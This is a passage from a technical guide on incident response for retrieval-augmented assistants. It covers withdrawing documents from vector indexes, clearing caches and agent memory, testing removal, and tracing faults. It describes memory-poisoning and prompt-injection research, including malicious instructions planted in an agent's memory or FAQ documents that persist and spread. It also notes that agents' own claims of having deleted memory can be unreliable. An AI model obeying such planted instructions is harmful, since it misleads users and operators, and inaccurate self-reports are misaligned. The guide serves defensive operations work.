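The notice also wrongly assured customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem didn't affect them. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for another connection, Drift Email, and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the link between Workspace and Drift, eight days after the first revocation. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was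 unaffected but that Drift Email had exposed one of its mailboxes. An operator with an inventory of Drift's connections could have disabled both connections on 20 August without waiting for proof that the second was compromised.

Salesforce made wider cuts, disabling Drift's connections to Salesforce, the messaging service Slack and the marketing tool Pardot. On 28 August it also disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform as a precaution, although nobody had found evidence of an attack through it. Salesloft's status log, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), shows that this connection was restored on 7 September.

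During those ten days, the AI agents on Salesloft's platform kept working from customer records they had copied before the cut. This was convenient because the worry was about access to Salesforce, and the records were sound. If an attacker had tampered with the records, the agents would have kept using the bad copies.

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, with some connections still to be restored. By then it had replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. It couldn't do the same for customers who had connected Drift to other applications with their own API keys, which are secret codes that identify one program to another. Those customers had to revoke each key in the other application. Drift's settings page listed the connections, but customers couldn't open it while Drift was offline. Anyone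 who hadn't already made their own list would have had to check their other applications one by one.

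## How is a single document removed from retrieval?

Cutting off a whole library because one page contains somebody's home address also removes thousands of good pages. An operator that has identified the page can keep it out of answers in three ways. The search software can drop any results that are on a block list of documents. The database can mark the page's chunks as deleted and skip them. Or it can erase the chunks' text and embeddings, then repair or rebuild the index.

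| Method | When it takes effect | How to undo it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block list | As soon as every search server has the new list | Take the entry off the list | Some search route doesn't check the list, or the document returns under another identifier |
| Deletion mark | Usually within seconds | Usually by importing the document again | A server searches slightly old data, or a scheduled import brings the document back |
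| Physical deletion | Often minutes or hours after a mark has already hidden the document | Import the document again, if a copy exists | Other documents become harder to find, investigators lose evidence, or an import brings the document back |

Many databases mark first and erase later, so an operator who clicks "delete" often gets both.

### Block lists

A block list leaves a document's chunks in the index, so investigators can still read them, and removing one entry from the list restores the document. This makes a block list a good tool for quarantine. Before Milvus, a widely used open-source vector database, had a delete function, users' only option was to filter unwanted records out of their search results by hand, according to a design note from LF AI & Data, the foundation that hosts Milvus.

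An entry should cover the whole document. Suppose the page with the address has seven chunks, which was the average in GOV.UK Chat's index in October 2025. If staff block six chunks but miss the one that contains the address, the assistant can still retrieve the address. Staff who look for the chunks with the assistant's own search, which might return five results at a time, will miss at least two.

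It is safer to block every chunk that carries the page's document identifier. This also blocks any chunks added if the page later gets longer. As with source labels, the import software has to attach the identifier to every chunk beforehand.

Like a source label, a block list works best if the software applies it before picking the nearest chunks. If the software retrieves five chunks and then discards three from the blocked page, the model has to answer from two, whereas filtering first still gives it five.

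If a database can't filter out blocked chunks before searching, the software can request more results than it needs and discard the blocked ones. If it needs five chunks and the blocked page has seven, requesting 12 always leaves at least five. With 1,000 blocked chunks, the same guarantee would take 1,005 results, which is wasteful. The software could instead request ten and search again only if fewer than five remain.

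### Deletion marks and their delay

A deletion mark, often called a tombstone, is stored in the database, so it applies to every program that searches the database. A block list in one assistant's software wouldn't stop another assistant from finding the document.

Setting the mark is almost instant, but large databases spread their work over several servers, and a search may run on one that hasn't received the mark yet. Zilliz, which sells a hosted version of Milvus, lets customers choose how much of this delay to accept. Zilliz's *Consistency Level* lists the default as "Bounded", which lets a search use slightly old data, and its programming reference, *ConsistencyLevel*, lists the default tolerance as five seconds. At 50 searches a second, up to 250 searches could run on data from before the deletion. DZone, a website for software developers, explained in 2022 that this is why users sometimes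 saw deleted records in Milvus results.

The "Strong" setting makes each search wait until the server has all the latest changes. This slows searches, but a program can request the setting for a single search, so engineers could prepare a switch that turns it on during an emergency.

Pinecone, another popular vector database, offers a weaker guarantee. Pinecone's *Check data freshness* warns only of a "slight delay" before searches reflect a change. The user shobrookj reported on Pinecone's forum that deleted records remained visible for several seconds, though Pinecone's serverless product was still in public preview at the time.

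Pinecone lets an operator check whether a deletion has taken effect. It numbers each change in order, and each search response includes the number of the latest change the search took into account. If the deletion was change 5, a response with number 5 or higher reflects the deletion, but one with number 4 may still include the page. Counting the records is less reliable because the total stays the same if an operator deletes seven chunks while an import adds seven others.

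Databases often have no command for undeleting a single record. An operator that expects to restore a document can instead add a field such as "quarantined" to each of its chunks and exclude chunks where the field is set to "yes". This is easy to reverse, but changing the field is also a database write, so it can take as long as a deletion to reach every server.

### How a graph index finds a chunk

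Databases mark deleted chunks first and erase them later partly because of how vector indexes work. Comparing a question's embedding with every embedding in the index is an accurate but slow way to find the nearest chunks, so large indexes often use a graph, in which each chunk is a point linked to a few dozen others. A search follows the links towards the question and measures the distance only to the points it comes across.

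*Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (Mishra, Naamad and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known design, Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW). The graph has several layers. The bottom layer contains every chunk, and each higher layer contains a random sample of the one below it, so links in higher layers tend to cover longer distances. A search starts at the top layer and repeatedly moves to the linked point closest to the question, until no linked point is closer than the current one. It then drops to the same point one layer down and continues.

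On the bottom layer, the search keeps a list of the closest candidates found so far, up to a limit of perhaps 200. It repeatedly takes the closest candidate whose links it hasn't followed, measures the distance from the query to each linked point, adds those points to the list and cuts the list back to the closest 200. When it has followed the links of every candidate on the list, it returns the closest five, or however many the assistant requested.

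Because a search looks at only a small part of the graph, it can miss something. Researchers measure this with recall:

**recall = true nearest chunks found ÷ number of chunks requested**

If the software asks for ten chunks and nine of those it gets are among the ten that really are nearest, recall is 0.9.

### Why removing a point can hide other documents

Suppose searches reach a chunk about nurseries through a chunk from the page with the home address. If the database erases the address page's chunk and its links, some searches will no longer reach the nurseries chunk, even though it is still in the index.

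To repair the gap, the software has to identify the points that linked to the deleted one. Most graph indexes store only each point's outgoing links, much as a web page contains its own links but no list of the sites that link to it. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this. The index can also store every incoming link, which doubles the link data and requires each update to change two lists. Or the software can search for incoming links when it needs them, but finding all of them requires scanning the entire graph.

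Mishra and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a search will take an equivalent route if the software links all of the deleted point's neighbours to each other. But a point with 32 neighbours would need up to 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 new links. After many deletions, the graph would be so dense that each search step would have to measure far more points.

A deletion mark avoids both problems. The search still passes through the marked point but leaves it out of the results. But marked points accumulate, take up memory and occupy places on the candidate list. If they were evenly spread, they would take about 10 of the 200 places when 5% of the points were marked, and 160 when 80% were. The search then has to do more work or return worse results.

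Databases therefore remove marked points periodically. Weaviate, another vector database, does this every 300 seconds by default, according to its *Vector index* documentation. Cleaning a very large index can slow the database down, so administrators can limit how many marked points each round removes. In *Disk usage for weaviate and tombstone cleanup*, a thread on Weaviate's forum, a user asked why disk usage had not fallen, even though their log from January 2025 showed one round removing 162,375 marked points in 45 seconds.

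Another reason Pinecone waits is that a server may still be answering a search from an old file, since Pinecone never alters a stored file and creates a new one for every change. Pinecone describes a cleaning program that runs every four hours on each shard (a portion of the database) and deletes a file only after checking twice that nothing still uses it. A deleted chunk can therefore stay in storage for hours after searches stop returning it, as can copies outside the index.

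### What the experiments found

Mishra and colleagues tested extreme deletion on four indexes of a million points each, two of them made from text passages. They removed 80% of the points in steps of 0.8% and measured search performance after each step. Marking gave the best recall, better even than rebuilding the index from scratch at every step. But by the end, each search compared the query with about three times as many points as it did under the team's own method, which erases a point and adds only the most useful links between its neighbours. That method's final recall was 5 to 10 percentage points lower than marking's and 2 to 5 lower than rebuilding's. Erasing points without any repair was fast, but recall fell more quickly than with any other method.

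Wu and colleagues also tried smaller deletions. When they removed 5% of the points, recall stayed fairly stable with every method they tested. The differences appeared when they removed half. These are their results for an index of a million image embeddings after 50% deletion:

| Repair method | Remaining points that a search can reach | Recall | Searches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolverine | 91.7% | 0.890 | 333 |
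| IP-Vamana | 97.7% | 0.972 | 740 |
| MERIT | 97.9% | 0.972 | 838 |

(They measured speed with each method adjusted to a recall of 0.93.)

Before the deletions, searches could reach about 99% of the points in all three indexes. After deletions with Wolverine, searches could not reach roughly 42,000 of the half million remaining points. Wolverine looks for incoming links to a deleted point among its neighbours and their neighbours. In a separate test, it found 42% of all such links on average, while IP-Vamana, which runs searches to find them, found 66%.

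MERIT, the team's own method, marks the point, runs a short search for only some of the points that link to it, and joins the neighbours with a few short links. It then raises the deleted point's version number. Each link stores the version number its target had when the link was created, so the old links to the deleted point no longer match, and searches ignore all of them, including any the short search missed.

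This also made MERIT fast. On another million-point index, it averaged 0.04 milliseconds per deletion, compared with 0.21 for IP-Vamana and 0.65 for FreshVamana, which marks points and cleans up in batches. Databases usually update a chunk by deleting the old version and inserting a new one, so Wu and colleagues also tested replacing 1% of the points at a time until they had replaced half. MERIT's recall remained stable on all three indexes, while IP-Vamana's fluctuated considerably on one.

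Removing a single page has almost no effect on retrieval quality. Seven chunks out of 700,000 are 0.001% of the index, far below the 5% at which every method Wu and colleagues tested still worked well. The effect could be a little larger for questions on the page's subject, because chunks from one page tend to lie close together and removing them leaves a concentrated gap.

Repair time is just as unimportant. In tests by Wu and colleagues, even a version of MERIT that adds more links than they recommend took an average of only 2.2 milliseconds per deletion. They ran 128 threads in parallel, so a single deletion may take longer than that. But even if it took 128 times as long, seven deletions would take about two seconds.

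An operator removing one page can choose between blocking it and deleting its chunks based on how fast and how reversible each option is. It would be natural to block the page first and delete its chunks once investigators have saved a copy.

### When the operator has to rebuild

Rebuilding the index makes more sense after a large removal, such as a third of a library. It also helps after many small removals, because deletions followed by insertions can leave points in an HNSW graph that no search can reach (*SHINE*, 2025). Oracle's database rebuilds its HNSW index automatically in the background once the number of changes passes a threshold.

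Some products require operators to rebuild the whole collection to remove one document. Lucidworks' *Encode into Milvus index stage* says that customers of its search product can't update or delete individual items. They have to import everything except the bad document into an empty collection and then switch the assistant to it. For an index of 700,000 chunks, this could take hours, and the old collection would keep supplying the home address until the switch, so the operator would need a block list in the meantime. The block list should stay in place afterwards, because a fault in the new collection might force the team to switch back.

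### Why removed documents come back

Deleting a page from the index doesn't delete it from the website or library it came from. Many assistants have a scheduled sync that compares the source with the index and copies over whatever is missing. The next sync may therefore import the deleted page again.

Caden (2025), in *Knowledge source not deleting despite multiple attempts*, wrote on the forum of Intercom, which makes customer-service software, that a regular sync had imported nearly 25,000 web pages, many of them duplicates. Caden tried several times to delete the source, but the syncs seemed to continue. Another user recommended leaving the pages in place and disabling them for the AI agent, which an administrator can do for many pages at once. This probably works better because the sync finds the pages already there and does not add them again.

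Google Cloud Search, a search service for companies, can restore an item after someone deletes it manually. According to Google's *Handle revisions after manual deletes*, the service first marks the item as deleted and keeps its version number, then restores the item if a later import has a higher number. A harmless edit, such as a spelling correction, could therefore bring the home address back. The service erases the item completely after 7 to 10 days. It then has no version number to compare, so presumably even an old copy would count as new.

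To prevent this, the import job must also check the block list. Aisera's *Retiring an Ingested Document* describes a command that stops the company's assistant from using a document and stops the sync from importing it, although the document remains in the source. GOV.UK Chat appears to offer similar protection through a list of banned pages and a command that deletes their chunks.

Whether the block lasts depends on the identifier it uses:

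| The block names | Same file imported again | File renamed or moved | Text edited | File copied elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The index's own number for each chunk | May fail | May fail | May fail | Fails |
| The file's path or web address | Works | Fails | Works | Fails |
| A permanent identifier from the source | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| A fingerprint of the text | Works | Works | Fails | Works if the text is identical |

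A permanent identifier is usually the best way to specify which document to remove, since it stays with the file when somebody renames or edits it. Chunk numbers are a poor choice because the import job may assign new ones each time. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from the text. Software can use it to find exact copies in other folders, but changing one comma produces a completely different code. Using both the identifier and the fingerprint covers most cases.

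Neither one catches near-duplicates, such as an earlier draft, a PDF version or an email that quotes the page. These mean almost the same thing as the blocked page, so their embeddings are close to its own, and they probably ranked just below it in the search results. If the software filters before the search, near-duplicates may take the blocked page's places in the results. The home address could then appear in the next answer with a different document as its source.

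The embeddings can also help find near-duplicates. Before deleting the page, staff can use each of its seven chunks as a search query and check the nearest results from other documents. A person should decide which of these to block, because an automatic rule that blocked everything similar could remove good guidance on the same subject. Aisera warns that duplicates can arrive from different sources, and its command works on one source at a time, so an administrator would have to repeat it for each.

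Deleted records can reappear without an obvious cause. In *Issue (Cache Invalidation?) with Bulk Deletion of Objects using Filters*, a Weaviate user reported that direct lookups no longer found deleted records, but hybrid searches, which combine closeness of meaning with keyword matching, occasionally returned them. Upgrading the software and changing its consistency setting hadn't helped. Staff should therefore test a removal with the same kind of search the assistant uses.

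### The Coalition for Secure AI's sequence

Removing the document is only one step when an attacker has tampered with it. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample playbook for such cases. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is a project of the standards body OASIS. The playbook deals with an attacker who adds misleading tags to an item so that the search ranks it wrongly. Once monitoring software has flagged the tags, the response has five steps:

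1. **Quarantine:** temporarily remove the item from the vector index, so that searches can't return it.
2. **Alert:** send the suspicious tags, with scores for their likely effect, to the team that looks after tags.
3. **Review by hand:** have a person remove, correct or approve each tag.
4. **Rebuild:** compute new embeddings for the items that passed the review and refresh the index.
5. **Log:** record the attempt in the security system and flag it for long-term monitoring.

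The quarantine takes effect before anyone reviews the item. This is sensible because a review could take hours, but every false alarm temporarily removes a good document. A block list or a "quarantined" field suits this step better than physical deletion because the reviewer can restore the item at once.

CoSAI has a similar playbook for poisoned records, in which an attacker plants whole entries in an agent's memory or document store. It adds a reset of the agent's state, if necessary, after the team purges the bad entries and updates the index, because the agent may already have acted on what it read.

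Neither playbook includes a step to stop the next sync or to look for near-duplicates. An operator that adopts either should block the document's permanent identifier in the import job during the quarantine and search for similar chunks during the review. It should also save the original chunks and tags before anyone cleans them, because the rebuild may have replaced this evidence by the time the team reaches the logging step.

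## How do operators know withdrawn content is gone, and when can a source return?

Deleting a page's chunks from the index stops new searches from finding them. But if the page was there for a week, the assistant has probably used it in answers, and other software may have stored those answers. An operator has to check at least seven places:

| Where the text survives | How it can reach a user again | What clears it |
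|---|---|---|
| Cached answers | The software reuses a stored answer for the same question or a similar one | Deleting every cached answer that used the page, or emptying the cache |
| Open conversations | The software sends earlier messages to the model with each new question | Ending the conversation or removing the affected messages |
| Long-term memory | The assistant looks up its own notes in a later conversation | Deleting the note and everything derived from it |
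| Summaries and files | The assistant writes a report, and a sync copies it into the index under a new identifier | Tracing each file, then deleting or rewriting it |
| Logs | Staff reuse old answers as examples or training data | Restricting access, then deleting the entries after the investigation |
| Backups | Engineers restore an old copy of the index | Applying the block list again before reopening |
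| Trained models | The model repeats text it learned in training | Returning to an earlier version or retraining without the page |

GOV.UK Chat avoids the last problem because the Government Digital Service doesn't train the models it uses. Operators that do train their models also need to deal with old conversations and summaries. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the standard methods for making a model "unlearn" material don't remove it from either, so it can return through them.

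### Open conversations

GOV.UK Chat uses a person's previous messages as context for new questions, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), and people can continue a conversation over several sessions.

Suppose a page gives last year's income limit for help with childcare. On Monday, a parent asks whether they qualify, and the assistant answers using the old limit. On Tuesday, the department corrects the page and the search index updates. On Wednesday, the parent returns to the same chat and asks, "What if I work two more shifts a week?" Even if the search finds the corrected page, the model also receives Monday's answer, so it could use either limit. If the search misses the page because the new question doesn't mention childcare, the old limit may be the only one the model has.

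According to ODI Labs, the Open Data Institute's assistant combines a follow-up question with the conversation history and the text it retrieved earlier. Text retrieved before its source was withdrawn could therefore keep going to the model for as long as the chat stays open.

GOV.UK Chat users can clear their chats, but they have no reason to if they don't know an answer was wrong. It is safer for the operator to end every conversation that contains the bad text. Clearing a chat also doesn't immediately remove it from GDS's servers.

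Editing an agent's history in the middle of a task is riskier. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) tested this on software-engineering agents. In every run where the software deleted all of one agent's tool results and reasoning, that agent listed the same directory repeatedly until it reached the run's limit. Removing one document would be a much smaller change, but the agent may already have made plans based on it. Restarting the task without the document avoids both problems.

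### Cached answers

To save money, software can store an answer and return it when somebody asks the same question again, without calling the model. A semantic cache also matches similar questions by comparing their embeddings. If it has stored an answer to "What is Dr Smith's home address?", it may return that answer to somebody who asks "Where does Dr Smith live?" The second question may never reach the index, so the assistant can still give out the address after operators delete the page from the index.

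Zeng and Jin (2026), in *FinCacheServe*, tested several caches on questions about company filings. In one test of 208 requests, which included rephrased questions and updates to the filings, a cache with a fixed expiry time and one that relied on similarity each led to 46 outdated outputs. Their own system records which version of each document an answer used, and when a document changes, it invalidates every answer that depended on it. It produced no outdated outputs and still answered about 53% of the requests without calling the model.

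*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) applies a similar definition to web pages, treating a cached entry as stale if any of its source pages has changed since the software stored it. The word "any" matters because an answer might draw on five pages, only one of which is bad.

An operator without such records can empty the whole cache. If the cache normally handles 53% of requests, calls to the model would rise from 47 to 100 per 100 requests until the cache refills. That is expensive but usually tolerable in an emergency. The operator should block the page first, because otherwise the assistant could use it again and put a new bad answer in the cache. Answers already being prepared from the page can also enter the cache after it is emptied, so it is worth emptying it again once they have finished.

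Some systems also cache search results. In a longer test by Zeng and Jin, a system that cached only retrieved text still produced one outdated output.

### How long bad entries last in memory

Long-term memory is harder to clear because the assistant rewrites it. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), one memory can leave traces in dialogue logs, summaries, vector indexes, learned lessons, shared stores and audit records.

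In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long a bad entry lasts in an agent's memory. For each of five memory systems, they placed one malicious instruction in material that the agent read during a task, then gave the agent further tasks in new sessions. More than 30 sessions later, the agent using Letta still retrieved the instruction in over half of the tasks and acted on it in about 15%. With the other four systems, the effect weakened over time.

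The instruction also spread into new entries in all five systems. In the team's basic test, 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction pulled up at least one of these newer copies. An operator that deleted only the original entry could therefore have left the agent following a copy.

Letting harmless memories accumulate doesn't reliably stop an agent from acting on a malicious one either. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's agent no longer acted on the instruction, but agents with the other four systems still did so in 1.5% to 5.3% of later tasks. *MemPoison* (2026) used a different measure and found a corruption rate of 39% to 44% even with 500 records in memory. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that shortening or summarising the memory didn't reliably remove malicious instructions. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes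 an attack whose effect lasts until somebody cleans or rebuilds the memory store.

### How well cleaning works

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could clean their own memories, using 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Once a bad entry was in memory, the agent removed or neutralised it in 86% of cases on average, but it managed this in only 56% of cases without losing any of the good memories it was supposed to keep.

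The success rate ranged from 21% to 93%, and both the lowest and highest rates came from the same memory system, A-MEM, with different agent software and models. An operator therefore can't predict how well cleaning will work from the memory system alone. It should test the procedure on its own combination of memory system, agent software and model before an emergency, and take a snapshot of the memory before cleaning so that it can restore any good entries the agent deletes.

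Operators should be as strict as Chen and colleagues, who compared the stored memory before and after cleaning and did not accept an agent's statement that it had deleted something as proof.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleted information survives in summaries. They gave an agent an invented secret code, had its memory summarised, and then deleted the original record. A single question still recovered the code in about two thirds of cases. Matching agents that had never received the code didn't produce it in any of 400 cases, so guessing can't explain the result. The main test used a small model that received the whole memory at once, so the rate may be different in a commercial assistant.

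Deleting every summary that drew on the record, and rebuilding it from any remaining records, reduced recovery to zero. This relied on a complete list of each summary's sources. An assistant that writes summaries should store such a list with each one, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards. Saleh and colleagues also tested a filter, which stopped the agent from saving the code again but had no effect on copies already in memory.

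### CoSAI's playbook for memory poisoning

CoSAI's incident framework has a separate playbook for memories that an attacker plants through ordinary use of an agent. Software checks new memory entries for duplication, drift in meaning and other suspicious signs. If it finds any, the operator suspends access to that part of the memory and isolates the session from users. The security team receives a snapshot of the memory, the logs and the queries that may have caused the entry. Analysts compare the entry with earlier, harmless ones to confirm the attack. The team then deletes or relabels the bad records, resets or retrains the agent if the attack affected its planning, and logs the incident.

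If several sessions share a memory, the operator should check the other sessions too, since the agent may have copied the entry before anyone noticed it.

The playbook goes from cleaning to logging without a step to test the result or tell users. CoSAI recommends both elsewhere in the framework, and its testing includes trying to reproduce the attack, but a team following only the playbook in an emergency could easily miss these steps. Operators should add a test before reconnecting the agent.

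### A procedure for testing removal

The same test works for a document, a memory or a whole source:

1. Write questions that only the withdrawn text could answer. For the childcare page, these should ask for last year's limit without mentioning the figure. A question that other pages also answer is no use.
2. Try the questions on an isolated copy of the assistant that still has the text. If they don't bring it up there, they prove nothing about the live system. Then try a copy that never had the text, to find out what the model can guess or already knows.
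3. On the live system, ask each question in several wordings, including short keywords and follow-up questions.
4. Use several accounts: a new one, one with an open chat that contains the bad answer, and one for each level of access. Test every channel as well.
5. For each question, save the raw answer, the list of retrieved chunks, a note of whether the answer came from a cache, and the full text that the software sent to the model.
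6. Repeat the test after the next scheduled sync, which may have imported the document again.

Step 5 takes the most work to prepare, because the software has to be recording these details before the emergency. CoSAI's list of things to log includes retrieved documents.

### Why a clean answer proves little

Suppose a tester asks GOV.UK Chat for the home address from the withdrawn page, and it declines to answer. The page may be gone, or the search may have found it and the final check may have blocked a draft containing the address. In the second case, another wording might get past the check. The retrieval log would show which happened, because it would list the page's chunk if the search had found it.

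Retrieval logs are also incomplete. A cached answer may involve no search, and text from earlier messages or long-term memory won't appear among the search results, so the tester also needs the full text sent to the model.

A test can also miss a surviving copy by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the copy affects one answer in 20 and each answer is independent, a tester who asks 20 questions has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The tester would need to ask 59 questions to bring that chance below 5%.

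In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much deleted information can remain recoverable when an assistant's answers no longer reveal it. They wrote 456 invented secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that revealed each secret only in combination. For example, one record might name a firm and another the firm's owner. They then deleted the messages that stated the secrets and measured two things. "Native recovery" is how often the assistant could still answer a question about the secret using its own search. "Residual recovery" is how often the same model could answer when given all the surviving evidence.

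In one configuration, after the software had deleted ten more messages that a model picked out as related, native recovery was only 4.2%. An operator testing that assistant would probably have concluded that the secret was gone. But residual recovery was 54.2%. Zhang and colleagues express the difference as a share:

**hidden-risk share = (residual recovery − native recovery) ÷ residual recovery**

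In this case, it is (54.2 − 4.2) ÷ 54.2, or 92%. A new search tool, or just a better question, could expose some of what the assistant's own search had missed. Across the study's five memory designs and four models, residual recovery after this extra cleaning was between 39% and 76%.

Searching the stores for the exact text is a useful extra check, but it can also miss content that a model can reconstruct. In another experiment by Saleh and colleagues, the memory contained the parts of a secret code in separate records, plus the rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases, even though the complete code appeared nowhere in memory.

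Automatic scoring can also hide a leak. Saleh and colleagues found that one model's score was zero even though 77 of its 104 raw replies contained the secret. The scoring software looked for the answer in a different field from the one the instructions told the model to use. A person should read at least a sample of the raw replies.

An operator can be fairly confident that it has removed a document from the stores it knows about. It is much harder to establish that nobody can work out a fact from what remains. If the fact is confidential, staff should also look for other records that point to it.

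### Bringing a source back

A source can return once the operator has fixed the cause and checked the content. A good test of the fix is to submit the bad page again to an isolated copy of the system and confirm that the filter now rejects it.

Checking the content can take a lot of work. If an attacker had access to a library of 100,000 files, staff could compare each file's fingerprint with those in a backup from before the attack. If 2,000 files were new or changed, staff could review those first. This works only if the backup predates the attack, and investigators often revise the date of the attack.

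Next, the operator can reconnect the source for a small group, starting with staff. CoSAI recommends a phased return with criteria and approvals, and closer monitoring than usual. A fixed group of users is better than a random share of requests, because with a random share one person could get answers with and without the source in the same conversation.

The trial has to be long enough to reveal the fault. Suppose the assistant gets 50 requests a second and the trial group sends 1% of them. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, the group will get a bad answer about every 33 minutes. A one-hour trial would have roughly a one-in-six chance of producing none, while a six-hour trial would produce about 11. Staff should check a sample of the answers as well as wait for complaints, because somebody has to notice the bad ones.

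During the trial, the operator should ask a fixed set of test questions and compare the answers with those from before the emergency. GDS already evaluates GOV.UK Chat using sets of questions paired with ideal answers. Answers that relied on the bad page should change, and most others should stay the same in substance. Wording varies from run to run, so running the old version twice helps show how much difference is normal.

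If the assistant's answers are sound, the operator can reconnect all users to the source. It should keep the bad document on the block list and be ready to switch the source off again. Automatic retries, like those in a circuit breaker, suit technical outages, but after a leak or an attack a person should decide when the source returns.

### Preserving evidence

CoSAI advises making forensic copies, including of the vector database, before containment, but a leak continues during the copying. Blocking the page first avoids this delay and leaves the chunks unchanged, so they can still be copied afterward. The same approach works for caches and memories if the software can stop using them without erasing them.

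Investigators need the raw answers as well as the questions, because asking the same question again may produce a different answer. They also need the model version, the system's instructions, the retrieved chunks, and a record of what staff switched off and when.

These copies can also leak. An evidence file that contains a home address should be stored where the assistant can't search, with few people allowed to open it and a date for deleting it. GDS keeps questions and answers for 12 months, so an investigation that might last longer would need its own copy of the relevant ones.

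### Correcting past answers

To correct past answers, the operator has to find them. *Application*, a page of GOV.UK Chat's documentation, uses "source" to mean a reference to a chunk that supported an answer. Searching these references for the childcare page should produce a list of the answers that used it. Staff should also read the rest of each conversation, because a later answer may repeat the wrong limit while citing a different page. If the assistant has a cache, its log must show who received each cached answer, or those people will be missing from the list.

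The operator then has to reach the people affected. GOV.UK Chat groups each person's conversations using a code from their government login, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS) privacy notice. GDS could use this code to put a correction in the chat where the wrong answer appeared. A notice in the app could reach people GDS can't identify, including anyone a user forwarded an answer to.

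A useful correction identifies the wrong information and gives the right information, the dates affected and anything the person should now do. A parent who didn't apply for help because of the old limit needs to know quickly, since they may be losing money every month. A wrong opening time given last week probably doesn't justify a message.

After a leak, the operator also needs to tell the person whose address appeared, even if they have never used the assistant. The stored answers can help the operator tell them how many people received the address and when. The law may set a deadline for this notice, so the operator shouldn't wait until the cleanup is finished.

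## How do operators find out what to disable?

Suppose a manufacturer's assistant tells a customer that a washing machine's two-year warranty lasts five years. The mistake could come from a help page, a live product database, an earlier message in the chat, the assistant's instructions or the model itself, and operators would need a different switch to disable each one.

### What to record about each answer

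Staff should start with the records of the bad answer. A busy assistant handles many questions at once, and its search software, tools and model may keep separate logs. CoSAI therefore recommends logging a trace ID, a code that links everything the system did for one request. These are the records an operator needs:

| Record | What staff can't decide without it |
|---|---|
| Trace ID | Which searches and tool calls belong to the bad answer |
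| Retrieved chunks, with their text | Which document to withdraw, or what it said before somebody edited it |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | Whether the database was wrong or the model misreported it |
| Full text sent to the model | Whether the mistake came from a document, the conversation or long-term memory |
| Version of the assistant's instructions | Whether a change to the instructions caused the mistake |
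| Model version and settings | Whether the mistakes began with a model update |
| Raw answer | Whether the model made the mistake or other software added it later |
| User account and access channel | Whether the fault affects everyone or only one group |

With these records, staff can search for "five years" in the text the model received. If the phrase is in a help page, that page is the most likely source of the error. If it is in the result of a tool call, they should check the database and its connector. If it is in an earlier answer, they have to trace that answer in the same way. If it isn't in the text, the model probably made it up, and disabling a data source won't help.

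Someone still has to read the passage to check whether the source is wrong or the model misread it. If the five-year warranty on the help page covers only the motor, and the assistant said it covered more, the page is right and the model misread it.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) logs the exact text sent to the model and the position of each chunk in it. This matters because software may retrieve ten chunks but pass only five to the model, and the other five can't have caused the mistake.

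When several customers report the same mistake, staff can look for chunks that the bad answers have in common. They should also check some good answers. A page of contact details might have been retrieved for 28 of 30 bad answers, but if it was also retrieved for 90% of the good ones, it is an unlikely cause. A warranty page retrieved for all 30 bad answers and only 1% of the good ones is a much more likely cause.

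Full prompts take up a lot of storage. CoSAI advises operators to decide what to keep, and for how long, when they design the system.

### Japan's framework for seeing and stopping faults

Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), rates operators on two abilities. Observability is how well staff can see what the system is doing and why. Controllability is how precisely they can limit the damage. Together these give four situations:

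| | Staff can control the system's parts | Staff can't control them |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can see the cause** | Ideal: they stop the faulty part quickly | Limited control: they see the fault but can't intervene |
| **Staff can't see the cause** | Limited observation: they stop too much | Unmanaged: the most dangerous situation |

The institute's main argument is that if an operator logs only questions and answers, staff can't tell whether a mistake came from contaminated data, came from a faulty outside service or was made up by the model. If a dataset contains personal information that the assistant shouldn't disclose, staff who can't find and isolate the file may have to shut down the whole system.

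This is convincing, but staff who can't see the cause may also shut off too little. If they have a switch for each source, they might turn off the wrong one and believe they have solved the problem.

The institute wants operators to build both abilities into a system from the start, as an addition to the incident-response guide from the American standards agency NIST. Its design has three main parts:

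- **A record of components.** This lists the models, data, outside services and agents, along with how they depend on each other. Developers update it whenever something changes.
- **An extended runtime.** This software tracks searches, documents and tool calls while the assistant is working. It also holds a list of containment measures that engineers have prepared, such as isolating one data source or switching to a backup.
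- **An "AI as an Incident Judge".** This AI works out the probable cause and chooses the smallest cut that would contain it. The runtime then makes the cut, and the system saves the result to speed up its response to similar incidents.

The institute also recommends a separate control interface that keeps working when the rest of the system malfunctions. In the longer term, it wants organisations to agree on common data formats and warn each other about new faults.

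All this is still a concept. The institute offers scenarios but no test results, and it leaves the detailed procedures to later guides. The incident judge is the riskiest part because it would have to read text that an attacker may have written to mislead it.

### A hypothetical promise of free returns

In a hypothetical scenario from the institute, a call-centre assistant answers from a database of frequently asked questions (FAQ). Company G made the language model, Company H adapted it for call centres and Company I uses it. An attacker hides an instruction in one FAQ document, telling the assistant to promise free returns whenever it consults that document.

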